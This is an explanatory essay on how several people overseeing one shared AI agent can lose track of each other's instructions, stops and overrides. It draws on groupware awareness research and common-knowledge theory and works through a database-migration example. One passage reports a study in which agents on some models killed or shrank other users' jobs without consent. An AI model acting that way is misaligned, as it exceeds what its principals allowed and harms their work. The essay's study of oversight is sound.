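# Mutual awareness among several human overseers of one AI agent

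## One agent, several overseers

Mutual awareness among people who oversee the same AI agent means that each knows what the others have told the agent, and knows that the others know it too. An agent here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a file editor or a database. An overseer is a person who can watch the agent and can instruct, correct or stop it. The subject hardly arose while an agent had a single overseer, who had given every instruction and could scroll back to find it. In 2026 several companies released agents that a whole team can instruct at once, so one colleague can undo another's instruction without either noticing.

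### How an agent works

The core of an agent is a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot change a file or query a database on its own, so software called the harness supplies the tools, runs them and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts a person's message into a prompt, which is the text the model receives. The model then produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as running a command and reporting the output. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the person instead of another tool call.

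A turn begins when the agent accepts an input and ends when it finishes its answer. With a chatbot, a turn is usually quick. But an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, as Bolin points out, so a turn may last long enough for three people to reconsider it while it is still running.

The context is everything in the prompt at a given moment: the standing rules, the messages so far, the tool calls and their results. Codex sends all of it again with every query, so an instruction affects the agent only as long as its text, or some trace of it, remains there. When a conversation nears the limit of the model's context window, the harness replaces it with something shorter, often a summary. According to *How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's guide to a competing coding agent, detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost at this point. An instruction can therefore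 disappear without anyone having withdrawn it.

Each message in the context has a role, which indicates how much weight the model should give it. In Codex, the roles from highest to lowest are system, developer, user and assistant. Whatever a person types gets the user role. A message contains only a type, a role and some content, with no field for a name. Codex doesn't need one because it runs on one person's computer. But if two colleagues typed into the same conversation in this format, the model would receive their messages as if they came from one user, unless the harness wrote their names into the text.

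Permissions limit what the agent may do and what it may do without asking first. Codex runs commands from its own shell tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network they can reach. The model's prompt includes a description of these limits and instructions on when to ask a person for approval. The sandbox does not cover tools from other sources, which must enforce their own limits. Claude Code has a manual mode that asks a person before every file edit and shell command, a plan mode that proposes changes without making them, and an automatic mode in which a second program reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones.

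Asking first matters most when nobody can undo the action. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so its edits can be undone, but Anthropic states that these copies cannot cover actions on remote systems such as databases, where a deleted table is lost unless someone has a backup. A request for approval is also not a very strong barrier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of such requests, which the company takes as a sign that approving can become a habit. Anthropic cites the figure in favour of its automatic mode, and most of the requests were probably harmless. With several overseers, the person who clicks "approve" may also not be the one who had the objection.

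### Instruction, correction, override, stop

An instruction is any message in which an overseer tells the agent what to do. A correction is an instruction that changes how the agent does a task it already has, such as "use the new date format" in the middle of a file conversion. Steering is when an overseer adds an instruction to a turn that is already running. Claude Code queues such a message and passes it to the model within the same turn, once the tool calls in progress have finished.

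A stop ends the agent's turn before the agent has finished it. In Claude Code, pressing Escape cancels the tool call in progress, and the agent then waits. The harness carries out the stop, so the model doesn't have to interpret it as it would a correction. A correction also includes what to do instead, which a bare stop leaves open. A stop doesn't undo anything the agent has already done, such as deleting a file.

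An override is an action that cancels or replaces another overseer's instruction, such as stopping a colleague's task or cancelling a colleague's stop. The same message can be both an override and a correction, because "correction" describes how a message relates to the task, while "override" describes how one person's action relates to another's. Whether a message is an override depends on what someone else said earlier, so an overseer who has not read the earlier message can override a colleague without knowing it. This cannot happen when a person works alone with an agent, though they can still forget their own instructions.

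### Why teams began to share an agent

In early 2026, each person usually worked with their own agent. The United Nations University wrote that spring that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, was designed for exactly one user, and that sharing an installation would make one user's files and conversation history visible to another. Colleagues with their own agents had to transfer results between the agents manually, explaining to one what another had already worked out.

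Anthropic took a different course on 23 June 2026 with Claude Tag, which places a single Claude in a channel on Slack, the workplace chat service, where any member can give it work. Cat Wu, head of product for Claude Code, told Fortune (2026) that the company's earlier tools were "very single player", while in a channel everyone can see the agent and steer it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) credits an internal version with 65% of its product team's code. That figure measures use, not how often colleagues' requests conflicted.

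Others followed within months. OpenClaw added shared cloud sessions in version 2.0 at the end of August, and says its own team now uses them to bring the right person into live work, or to hand the work over, "with the context intact". On 27 October Delta, a product of the software company Zed Industries, began letting people share a Claude Code conversation along with its unfinished code. *Claude Code is now multiplayer* (Dethlefsen, 2026) says this lets a teammate join without waiting for a pasted summary. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, opened its Projects to several people on 10 November. In *Cursor Projects is now multiplayer*, Khandelwal, writing for the company, describes an engineer who took over on-call duty and whose agent already had the list of open incidents.

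In Claude Tag and OpenClaw, people share a single agent. Delta and Cursor come close to this, but each person in a Delta thread still uses their own Claude session, with the shared conversation as context, and each member of a Cursor Project has their own coordinating agent.

A demonstration that OpenClaw gave in San Francisco shows what people hope to gain from sharing one agent. 凤凰网's *OpenClaw推出多人协作功能，多人共享同一AI智能体* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two laptops connected to one agent and a large screen with a 3D scene. Visitors typed "Add the Statue of Liberty" on the first laptop and "Make that three times bigger" on the second, and the statue grew. The agent could tell what "that" meant because both messages were in the same context. This was about the easiest case one could choose, since the second instruction built on the first, the typing on one laptop appeared live on the other,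 and everybody could see the result on the large screen.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides better evidence for sharing an agent than vendors' demonstrations do. It compared a single agent serving every user with teams of agents, one per user, in four simulated settings. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With the model Claude Opus 5, the single agent reached 64% of the best achievable value, while the team reached 30%, even though its agents could message each other. With some other models, agents killed or shrank jobs belonging to other users' agents without consent, several times per run.

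The single agent does not always do better. In a setting where agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic, the same researchers gave the team stricter booking instructions, and it overtook the single agent, with 95.3% success against 84.3% with Opus 5. The budget test also left out what makes a shared agent hard to oversee. Each researcher in that test stated their wishes once, in an opening message, and nobody later corrected or stopped the agent. The study therefore gives a reason to put everyone's requests before one agent, but it doesn't show what happens once people start to change each other's requests.

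### The running example

A company is using an AI agent to copy its customer database to a new server, one table at a time. Three employees are the agent's principals, meaning people whose instructions it should act on. The agent has no rule about whose instructions take priority.

- **10:00.** Ana, from engineering, tells the agent to delete the old tables after copying them.
- **10:05.** Ben, from security, tells it to delete nothing until someone has checked the backup.
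- **10:06.** Chloe, from product, asks it to complete the move by noon.
- **10:10.** Ben stops the agent. He gives no reason.
- **10:20.** Ana, who has read neither Ben's message nor anything that would tell her why the agent stopped, resumes it.

Ordinary software allows this. Anthropic says that in Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can steer a running session by replying in its thread, even if someone else started it. The thread has a Stop button, and mentioning Claude again resumes the work. Channel members also share the same access, so the agent's permissions would not distinguish Ana from Ben. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* states that everyone who can operate an agent can make it do anything it can do.

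Four separate things go wrong between 10:00 and 10:20.

The first is an unseen instruction. Ben's 10:05 message entered the agent's context, but Ana never read it. From then on, the agent had more complete information about the task than Ana, who had set it. This can happen even when people read everything on the screen. If someone deletes a reply in a Claude Tag thread, the agent keeps the version it has already read, but a colleague who arrives later sees the conversation without it.

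Then there is an apparent conflict between the instructions. Ana wants the old tables deleted after copying, and Ben wants them kept until someone has checked the backup. The agent can satisfy both by copying the tables, waiting for the check, and then deleting them, but Chloe's deadline may make this impossible. If the check is finished by 11:30 a.m., the agent can follow all three instructions. If it takes until 3 p.m., one of them has to give way, unless by "complete" Chloe only meant that customers should be using the new server, in which case the old tables can stay for a week. Someone has to ask Chloe what she meant, because a screen showing all three messages side by side would not reveal it.

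Ben's stop is a separate failure because it comes without an explanation. Ana can't tell whether he stopped the agent because of an urgent danger or because he wanted to read something first. If she can't see who pressed the button, she can't tell the stop from a crash either. Claude Tag posts the name of the person who stopped it, which would at least tell Ana whom to ask, but Ben would still have to give the reason.

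Finally, there is the uninformed resumption. Ana overrides Ben's stop without knowing it. If she had known about the unchecked backup and judged the risk acceptable, this would be an ordinary disagreement between colleagues, though possibly a serious one. Instead, she restarts work that may permanently destroy customer records because she assumes there is no obstacle. Ben's instruction is probably still in the context, so whether the tables survive depends on how the model weighs a prohibition from 10:05 against a "carry on" from 10:20.

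Fixing one of these failures would not fix the others. If Ana had read Ben's message at once, the clash with Chloe's deadline would have remained. A full explanation from Ben at 10:10 would have had no effect if Ana did not open the thread before she pressed resume. Chloe may have read every word and still not realised that a backup check she did not know about had to finish before her noon deadline could be met. Ben could not tell whether Ana's silence meant that she agreed or that she was in a meeting. What should each of them have seen, and by when? Would seeing it have been enough?

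## What one overseer can know about another

Colleagues lost track of each other in shared software long before any of it contained an AI agent. Groupware, meaning software that several people use together, often from different places, goes back at least to 1968. In the mid-1980s researchers began building groupware designed from the start for more than one user. Most of these systems were shared drawing programs, and Greenberg and Gutwin (1998), in *From Technically Possible to Socially Natural Groupware*, recall that they showed people little of what the others were doing. XSketch, for example, sent a line to the other person's screen only after the first person had finished drawing it, apparently to save network traffic, so both people ended up with the same picture without seeing each other draw.

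Researchers call the missing knowledge "awareness". Their definitions and experiments concern people who edit a drawing or a document directly, so applying them to Ana, Ben and Chloe, who change a database only through an agent, takes some care.

### What awareness means

In 1992 Dourish and Bellotti, in *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces*, defined awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that serves as a context for one's own. People need to know both the content of a colleague's activity and its character, by which they mean its significance for the group and its goals. When Ben stops the agent at 10:10, anyone who looks can see the content of his action, since the agent is no longer copying tables, but not its character, because an idle agent looks the same whatever his reason was.

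Research on pilots produced a finer division. The military used the term "situation awareness" for what fighter pilots lacked when everything moved too quickly for them to control. In 1995 Mica Endsley, who studies how people operate complex machines, divided it into three levels. A person first perceives the relevant elements of the environment, then comprehends what they mean for the task, and then predicts their state in the near future. Ana fails at the first level because she never sees Ben's message. Chloe may have seen it but failed at the second, if she did not connect the backup check with her own deadline. At the third level, an overseer would foresee what the agent will do when somebody presses resume.

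Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, treat workspace awareness as a special kind of situation awareness. They define it as an "up-to-the-moment understanding" of how someone else is acting on the shared workspace. Ana would have workspace awareness if she knew that Ben had told the agent to leave the old tables alone. It would not be enough to know that the agent has copied a table, which is not yet knowledge about a person, or that Ben is at his desk this morning, which is not about his part in the task.

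Gutwin and Greenberg also explain how people keep such knowledge current, using a model by the psychologist Ulric Neisser. What people already know guides where they look, and what they find there changes what they know. A pilot who expects another aircraft notices small changes in the sky that they would otherwise miss. The same cycle can keep Ana from finding Ben's objection. She has no reason to suspect one, so she does not search the thread where he posted it. For someone in her position, software would have to put the message where she is already looking, which at 10:20 is the resume button.

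### The elements, and what they become with an agent

Gutwin and Greenberg divide workspace awareness into elements, each corresponding to a simple question about another person. They drew these elements from earlier research and from their own observations of people at tables, in offices and in control rooms. The first ten in the table below concern the present, and the last five concern the past. The right-hand column applies each one to people who oversee one agent.

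| Element | Question in a shared workspace | Question when several people oversee one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone in the workspace? | Is any other overseer following the agent now? |
| Identity | Who is participating? | Which people are instructing the agent on this task? |
| Authorship | Who is doing that? | Whose instruction is the agent carrying out? Who stopped it? |
| Action | What are they doing? | Is a colleague writing an instruction, approving a step or stopping the agent? |
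| Intention | What goal is that action part of? | What did the colleague want to achieve with that instruction or stop? |
| Artifact | What object are they working on? | Which table, file or step does the instruction concern? |
| Location | Where are they working? | In which thread or session is the colleague instructing the agent? |
| Gaze | Where are they looking? | Which message or result is the colleague reading? |
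| View | Where can they see? | Which messages, tool calls and results can the colleague open? |
| Reach | Where can they reach? | What can the colleague make the agent do, or stop it from doing? |
| Action history | How did that operation happen? What has a person been doing? | What has each overseer told the agent so far, and which tool calls followed? |
| Artifact history | How did this artifact come to be in this state? | Which instructions and tool calls left the table as it is? |
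| Event history | When did that event happen? | Did the instruction arrive before or after the agent deleted the table? |
| Presence history | Who was here, and when? | Who was following the agent when the instruction arrived? |
| Location history | Where has a person been? | Which threads and results has the colleague already been through? |

Reach changes the most when the term is applied to overseeing an agent. In a drawing program it means the area of the canvas where a person can change things, and Gutwin and Greenberg remark that it sometimes extends beyond what the person can see. An overseer's reach is whatever the agent can do on her instruction, and it normally extends beyond what she can see. By pressing resume, Ana can delete tables she isn't looking at, on a server whose password she may not have.

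An interface does not need to show all fifteen elements. Gutwin and Greenberg say the choice should depend on how closely people work together, which determines how much detail they need, and on how often an element changes, which determines how often the display has to update. An element that never changes needs no display. In a Claude Tag channel, where all members share the same access, one standing notice could cover everyone's reach. Authorship can change with every message, so its display would have to update as often.

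### How people pick it up

People rarely ask each other these questions aloud. Gutwin and Greenberg describe three ways in which they get the answers anyway.

Consequential communication is information that people give off just by working where others can see or hear them. When an airline captain reaches over to lower the landing-gear lever, the first officer notices the movement without paying attention to it, and so learns that the captain is lowering the wheels. Pilots seem to rely on this a good deal. In a study by Leon Segal that Gutwin and Greenberg cite, crew members spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it.

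Feedthrough is information about a person's action that others get by seeing the object it changes. In the Calgary air traffic control centre, the departures controller cannot watch everything the arrivals controller does, but can infer what that colleague has been doing when an aircraft's status on the display changes from "approaching" to "landed". Feedthrough works even if the two people sit in different rooms, or if one looks at the object an hour after the other changed it.

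Intentional communication covers speech and gesture. People can ask a colleague what they are doing, but they also learn from talk that isn't addressed to them. Navigation teams on navy ships speak over an open circuit, so each member hears the others' exchanges, and senior members use this to monitor junior ones. People also comment on their own actions to nobody in particular. In a newspaper-layout task that Gutwin and Greenberg observed, participants kept saying things like "I'm going to cut this article".

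Dourish and Bellotti give three reasons why it works badly to require explicit reports of what people did and why. The writer does the work, while others get the benefit. The writer has to guess what will be relevant to them. And the report arrives when the writer sends it, which may not be when a colleague needs it. Ben's silent stop fits the first reason. He is worried about the backup, and typing an explanation would take time and help only Ana and Chloe.

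Dourish and Bellotti preferred software that automatically collects information about people's activity and shows it in the workspace itself. Their evidence came from recordings of four groups using ShrEdit, a text editor in which several people could type in the same document at once. Each group had three designers, in separate locations but connected by audio or video, who had 90 minutes to plan an unstaffed post office. The editor gave them no roles or reporting forms, and they moved fluently between working alone and working together. But it did not show where a colleague's cursor was, so they had to ask. One designer asked, "What are you doing?" and another answered, "I'm down in the fax stuff." The study did not compare ShrEdit with another editor, so it shows that people can coordinate this way, but not that they do it better than with roles or reports.

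### What an agent in the middle changes

Software had already weakened these signals before agents arrived. Gutwin and Greenberg's *A Framework of Awareness for Small Groups in Shared-Workspace Groupware* compares a person who picks up an object and carries it away with one who selects it on a screen and presses the delete key. Onlookers learn far more from the first action, which also takes longer. With an agent, the person no longer even presses the key. Ana types one sentence at 10:00, and the agent may make the resulting deletions an hour later, while she is in a meeting.

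A shared agent weakens feedthrough most. The departures controller in Calgary could infer a colleague's action from a word on a display because landing aircraft was that colleague's job. This worked because different people made different changes. With a shared agent, every change comes directly from the agent. A changed file shows that the agent acted, but not whose instruction caused the action. This also makes much of the intention harder to infer, since people often guess the purpose of an action from knowing who did it. Had Ana known that someone from security was behind the stop, she would probably have thought of data loss before she thought of a crash.

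Some instructions produce no feedthrough. Ben told the agent to delete nothing. If the agent obeys, the old tables look exactly as they would have if Ben had never written. Prohibitions are common in oversight, and another overseer can't tell from the object that the agent is obeying one. They can learn of it only from the instruction itself, the agent, or the person who gave it.

Several overseers can also influence a single tool call. The agent might copy a table because Ana asked for it, leave the original in place because Ben wanted it kept, and choose a faster method because Chloe wants to finish by noon, so labeling the call with one name would be misleading. The harness can record who typed each message and the order of the tool calls that followed. Attribution, the recorded link from an instruction or an agent action to the person behind it, is therefore more reliable for instructions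 than for the agent's actions, because the order of events doesn't prove which message led the model to make a particular call. The model can generate an explanation, but it may be wrong.

Unlike a drawing program, however, an agent takes its instructions in words. Dragging a box doesn't show Ben's purpose, but when he tells an agent to keep the tables until someone has checked the backup, he puts what he wants in writing. In a shared thread, his colleagues can see the message, much as the navigators overhear each other on their open circuit, and unlike speech, it can still be read twenty minutes later.

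Joshi and Yeh (2026), in *Show Me Your Prompts!*, measured how much seeing a partner's prompts, as well as the resulting text, helps people follow that partner's thinking. Sixteen people in eight pairs wrote short persuasive essays in a shared editor. One partner wrote for about four minutes with a language model's help while the other watched, and then they swapped. Each pair tried four versions of the editor. In the first, the watcher saw only the new text appear, which is pure feedthrough. The second labelled the text "Generated by AI". The third added the writer's prompt and the original passage once the writer had accepted the result, and the fourth showed everything live, including the typing of the prompt. Afterwards the watchers rated, from 1 to 7, how well they could follow their partner's thinking. The median was 2 with the bare text, 3 with the label, 6 with the prompt shown afterwards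 and 7 with everything live.

The note resembles a log entry such as "changed by agent". It showed that an AI had been at work but hardly improved understanding. One participant thought it made matters worse, because it gave a reason to distrust the text and no means of judging it. Seeing the prompt accounted for most of the improvement, and people did not have to watch it being typed. These findings are limited because the ratings measure only how well people felt they understood, the partners already knew each other, and watching was their assigned job. Only one person prompted at a time, so nobody had to wonder whose prompt it was, and the experiment therefore bears on lost intention but not on lost authorship.

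When people can create several agents, they seem to protect authorship by dividing the agents among themselves. Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, gave 30 people in 14 teams an editor with AI agents for a week of real writing. Any team member could create agents and tasks, change any agent, start any task and inspect a log of what the agents had done. The teams created 39 agents and changed existing ones eleven times, and the agent's creator made ten of those changes. When someone started a task by hand, that person had created the task 85% of the time. In interviews, nearly all teams described an agent as belonging to whoever had made it. This habit lets colleagues guess which person is behind an agent's work. Ana, Ben and Chloe share one agent, so they cannot make that guess.

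### Ana's view at 10:20

Suppose the agent has copied six tables by 10:10 and deleted none. When Ana looks at the database at 10:20, she sees the six old tables and six new ones, and she also sees that the agent is idle. The agent may have crashed, or it may have finished copying and reached a time limit before deleting anything. It may also be waiting for someone to approve the first deletion, or a colleague may have stopped it. Ana cannot tell which from feedthrough alone. Resuming the agent is reasonable after a crash or a time limit, does nothing useful if it needs an approval, and may be a serious mistake if a colleague stopped it.

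Ana and Ben don't share a desk, so they also lack consequential communication, the information people give off just by working. Ana can't, for example, see Ben frown at the backup log and reach for the mouse. Her only remaining source is the thread, which she hasn't opened.

A single line next to the resume button, "Ben stopped the agent at 10:10", would tell Ana about authorship and event history, but not intention. If the interface also displayed Ben's last instruction, she could make a good guess at his intention. For example, if he told the agent at 10:05 to delete nothing before a backup check, he probably stopped it because he was worried about deletions, though he may have noticed something new at 10:09. Other elements, such as what Ben is reading now and in which window, would barely help her. The agent in the middle has hidden two of the few elements Ana needs at 10:20, authorship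 and intention.

### Experiments on awareness displays

In a 1996 usability study, Gutwin and Greenberg, with Mark Roseman, first examined whether people work better when software shows them such things. They tested awareness widgets, which are small displays added to a groupware screen, and found qualitative evidence that they were useful, particularly a miniature of the whole workspace in a corner of the screen. Their first miniature showed only objects moving. They then added shaded rectangles to mark what each person had on screen and tiny copies of everyone's pointers. A further version added portraits to identify each person.

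Gutwin and Greenberg (1998) followed this with a controlled experiment in *Effects of Workspace Awareness Support on the Usability of Real-Time Distributed Groupware*, which appeared in a journal the next year. Forty people, working in pairs, built pipelines on a shared canvas four times as wide and as high as the screen. Everyone had a miniature of the canvas. For ten pairs, it marked only the user's own position and showed an object the partner moved in its new place only after the partner put it down. The other ten pairs had a "radar view", which also showed the partner's position and pointer, and showed objects as they moved. Partners could talk and see each other, but could not see each other's screens.

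Each pair did three tasks. In the Follow task, one partner had a map with ten places to weld and had to lead the other, who had no map, to each of them. In the Direct task, one partner gave the other spoken instructions for adding six pieces of pipe, and could see the result only in the miniature. In the Copy task, one partner had a picture of a structure and the other had to build the same thing from an identical stockpile at the far end of the canvas. The researchers timed the pairs and counted the words they used to indicate places or pieces.

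| Task | Mean time, radar view | Mean time, plain overview | Mean words, radar view | Mean words, plain overview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 3.2 min | 4.6 min | 99 | 221 |
| Direct | 3.2 min | 4.4 min | 224 | 281 |
| Copy | 3.4 min | 3.1 min | 129 | 73 |

Pairs with the radar view were about 30% faster in the Follow task and 27% faster in the Direct task, both statistically significant differences. They used significantly fewer words only in Follow, where the partner without a map moved their own rectangle on top of the other's, and the partner with the map could keep working instead of composing descriptions. In the Direct task, pairs were faster because the guide saw a wrong move as it began and could call out "oh, not too far". With the plain overview, the guide learned of a wrong move only when the partner put a piece down. By then the partner had sometimes moved on, so the next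 direction started from the wrong place.

In the Copy task, the extra information made no significant difference to how long the pairs took or how many words they used. Gutwin and Greenberg attribute this to how the pairs communicated. A partner with the plain overview could drop a piece to show which one they meant, which was nearly as clear as dragging it across a radar view. More of the pairs with the radar view described the pieces in words, which was slower. One participant said she kept forgetting that she and her partner could both see the same miniature. An awareness display can therefore fail to help because people already have an easy way to get the information, or because they don't think to use the display.

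Right after each task, the groups with and without the radar view gave similar ratings for difficulty, effort and concentration. The pairs then switched displays, and once people had tried both, all 38 who answered preferred the radar view. Those who lost it became slower despite their practice, by about 40 seconds in the Follow task and 30 seconds in the Direct task. The ratings may have shown no difference because participants had not yet seen another display to compare theirs with. For the same reason, overseers can't be relied on to complain about an interface that hides their colleagues from them.

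These are good reasons to show a colleague's actions as they happen when describing them in words is slow. The Direct task is closest to oversight, because one person watches and corrects what another does. But there were only two people, both present throughout, and neither ever had to ask who had moved a pipe. They also shared a goal and could take out a wrong piece. We can't tell from the pipeline tasks whether a line about Ben's stop would have changed what Ana did. Gutwin and Greenberg expected smaller gains in real work, where only part of any task depends on knowing what the other person is doing.

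### Where the framework stops, and what a plan adds

Gutwin and Greenberg explicitly limit their framework to groups of two to five people who work at the same time on a flat, medium-sized surface, with objects they can see and move. The framework is meant for making and arranging things, with decision-making secondary. Three overseers are within the size limit, but the other limits fit them less well. A database on a distant server is visible only when a program displays it, and what the overseers most need to see is often an instruction, which has no place on a surface. The conflict between Ana's wishes and Ben's also requires a decision, which a better view of the tables won't provide.

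The assumption that everyone works at the same time is the least realistic one for an agent whose turn can last for hours. Ana is absent for the ten minutes that matter. For such cases, Dourish and Bellotti suggested a semi-synchronous workspace, which shows what people who are present are doing alongside traces of those who have left. Their simplest example was the change bar, a mark in the margin beside altered text. Software could add who made the change and what kind it was. For an overseer who arrives late, the elements in the lower part of the table matter more than presence or gaze.

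The framework also has no elements for the future, although Gutwin and Greenberg see anticipating others as one of the uses of awareness. An early version, in their 1996 paper *Workspace Awareness for Groupware*, included "expectations" as an element. By 2001 they had decided to leave the future out, reasoning that software can gather information about the past and present, whereas a belief about the future, such as what a person is about to draw, requires inference and prediction.

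An agent can write down what it is about to do, as Claude Code does in its plan mode. Software can display that plan, so overseers can read part of what they would otherwise have to predict, which is Endsley's third level. If "next step: delete the six old tables" had appeared beside the resume button, Ana would have known what pressing it would do, even without knowing that Ben had objected. Chloe might have gained more, because a plan that listed "wait for backup check" ahead of "delete old tables" would have shown her at 10:06 the obstacle to her noon deadline, without her having to work it out from two other people's messages.

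A plan shows only part of what will happen next. The agent may depart from it when a tool call returns something unexpected, and a plan from 10:00 is out of date at 10:05 unless the agent revises it after Ben's message. A plan also covers only the agent's actions, so no plan on the screen at 10:09 would have shown Ana that Ben was about to press stop.

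## Seeing an instruction, and knowing that the others have seen it

Suppose the interface includes the line beside the resume button, and Ana reads there that Ben stopped the agent at 10:10. Ben doesn't know that she has read it, because the line shows only his own action. He therefore can't tell whether he can go and check the backup or should keep watching the agent in case she restarts it.

### Four states

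An instruction can be in any of four states among a group of overseers.

| State | Definition | Ben's 10:05 instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The instruction is in a log that every overseer can open. | True from 10:05 |
| Seen by each | Every overseer knows of the instruction. | False at 10:20, because Ana has not read it |
| Known to be seen | Every overseer knows that every overseer knows of it. | Would require, among other things, that Ben knows Ana has read it and Ana knows Chloe has |
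| Common knowledge | Everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. | Would require every further level too |

The last three definitions come from *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990), which studies computers that exchange messages. The paper uses Eφ for "everyone in the group knows φ" and E²φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and defines common knowledge as the infinite conjunction Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ … Mutual awareness of an instruction requires E²φ.

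An overseer who has access to an instruction doesn't necessarily know about it. Halpern and Moses point out that if computers share one memory and know whatever is in it, all these levels of knowledge coincide. A shared log would have the same effect for Ana, Ben and Chloe only if each of them knew everything in it.

A puzzle that Halpern and Moses retell shows why the levels matter. Two children have mud on their foreheads, and each sees the other's mud but not their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both children already knew there was mud, but neither knew that the other knew. After the announcement, each can reason that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have answered "yes" to the first question. Since neither did, both answer "yes" to the second. If the father had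 told each child privately, they could not have worked it out. Similarly, if Ben sends Ana and Chloe separate private messages, both learn of his instruction, but neither learns that the other has it.

### When messages can go missing

Could the overseers reach common knowledge by confirming each other's messages? In a puzzle that the computer scientist Jim Gray posed in 1978, two divisions of an army are camped on hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. Their generals can communicate only by messengers the enemy may capture.

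General A sends General B the message "attack at dawn", and the messenger gets through. A doesn't know that the message arrived and won't attack without knowing, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement, but B doesn't know whether that arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the latest sender is always unsure whether their message got through.

Halpern and Moses prove that no number of delivered messages is enough. Suppose a plan works with k + 1 delivered messages, but no plan works with k. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the plan guarantees that both generals attack or neither does, the receiver must attack even if that message never arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary and k would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption. With no messages, B never hears of the plan, so the generals never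 attack.

Their general theorem is that communication cannot create common knowledge when messages may go missing. A fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so without any messages, as when a clock that everyone can see reaches five.

Even if delivery is guaranteed, an uncertain delay prevents sender and receiver from fully establishing that each knows the other knows about the message. When a message takes either no time or ε seconds, and the sender can't tell which, each further round of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds, and the rounds never end. A shared clock solves this if the message includes its sending time, because both sides can then work out when it must have arrived. But this guarantees only delivery, and a colleague in a meeting may not look at the screen for an hour.

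The generals insist on certainty, but *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) showed that players who accept some risk can also fail to coordinate. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*, Lizzi and Joanna each choose A or B. In the first of two possible situations, which has probability 0.51, A is better for each player whatever the other player does. In the second, which has probability 0.49, both do best if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses more than she would gain if both chose it. Only Lizzi learns which situation they are in. If it is the second, her computer notifies Joanna's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message until one is lost. Each message has a small probability ε of being lost.

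If Joanna receives nothing, the situation that favours A (0.51) is more likely than a lost message (0.49ε), so she chooses A. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message was lost, with probability ε, or the reply was, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that it was the message is 1/(2 − ε), slightly more than half. Lizzi therefore thinks Joanna will probably choose A, so she chooses A too. The same reasoning applies after every further confirmation, so even after fifty of them both choose A, although both know they would do better if they both chose B.

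*Faulty Communication*, a later study of variations on the game, finds that the result also holds for larger groups that meet in public but never all together. For three overseers, a call between Ana and Ben followed by one between Ben and Chloe is not the same as a meeting of all three.

Real people seldom carry this induction to its end, and Strzalecki calls the game a standard illustration of that. The problem also depends on the confirmations continuing indefinitely. If Joanna's computer sent no replies, Joanna could sensibly choose B whenever she received the message, and Lizzi could sensibly choose B because the message would very probably arrive.

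A shared agent makes this even easier, because the overseers rarely have to act at the same moment. If deleting tables requires approval from both Ana and Ben, each can send an approval to the harness without having to know what the other knows. The harness starts the deletion only once it has both approvals, so if one goes missing, the tables stay as they are.

### How people treat public information

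Thomas and colleagues tested in 2014 whether people distinguish these states. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the set-up. Participants played a baker who could make hot dog buns. This was a gamble unless the butcher made hot dogs, and the butcher did so only when the price was high enough. In the private condition, a messenger told only the baker the price. In two shared conditions, both learned the price, but one of them didn't know part of what the other knew. In the common-knowledge condition, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

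About 10% of participants took the gamble with private knowledge, and just under half did with shared knowledge. Participants took it most often when the information came over the loudspeaker. They evidently distinguished between both people knowing something and its being announced, though a baker's choice in a story is quite different from a decision about a live database.

Nobody can think through an endless series of beliefs. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people instead infer common knowledge from seeing that an event is public. Their participants read about events such as a car crash that two neighbours witnessed together. They were 87.7% confident that the characters knew of the event, and 72.5% confident in beliefs with six levels of "she knows that he knows". When asked indirectly,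 63.3% of participants judged that beliefs of any depth were justified.

But 23.3% made the same judgment when one character had learned of the event without the other knowing. Ben could make this mistake at 10:05. His message is in a thread everyone can open, so it feels public to him, although nobody has seen anyone else read it.

### Enough evidence for the purpose

People in conversation settle for less than common knowledge. In *Grounding in communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) use the term grounding for the way speaker and listeners work together until they mutually believe that the listeners have understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion goes back to *Contributing to Discourse* (Clark and Schaefer, 1989), which argues that saying the right sentence at the right time is not enough. A question, for instance, succeeds only once the answer shows that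 the other person understood it.

How much evidence of understanding people need depends on what is at stake. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Brennan gives the example of a man arranging to meet someone. If he hates being left waiting in public places, he will want stronger evidence that the other person has understood.

Reading a conversation afterwards also creates less shared understanding than taking part in it. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) studied how speakers describe figures to a new partner after discussing them with someone else. Speakers treated a partner who had only heard the earlier conversation much like someone who knew nothing of it. Even when the new partner had also seen the figures, speakers described them less efficiently than they did to someone who had taken part. So an overseer who has read the whole thread may still need an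 explanation that its participants do not.

Whether a log is enough to keep overseers informed depends on what happens if one of them misses or misunderstands a colleague's action. A log is enough when an instruction can go unread without harm. For example, if Chloe asks the agent to report after every ten tables, Ana can look up the instruction if she wonders why the reports appear.

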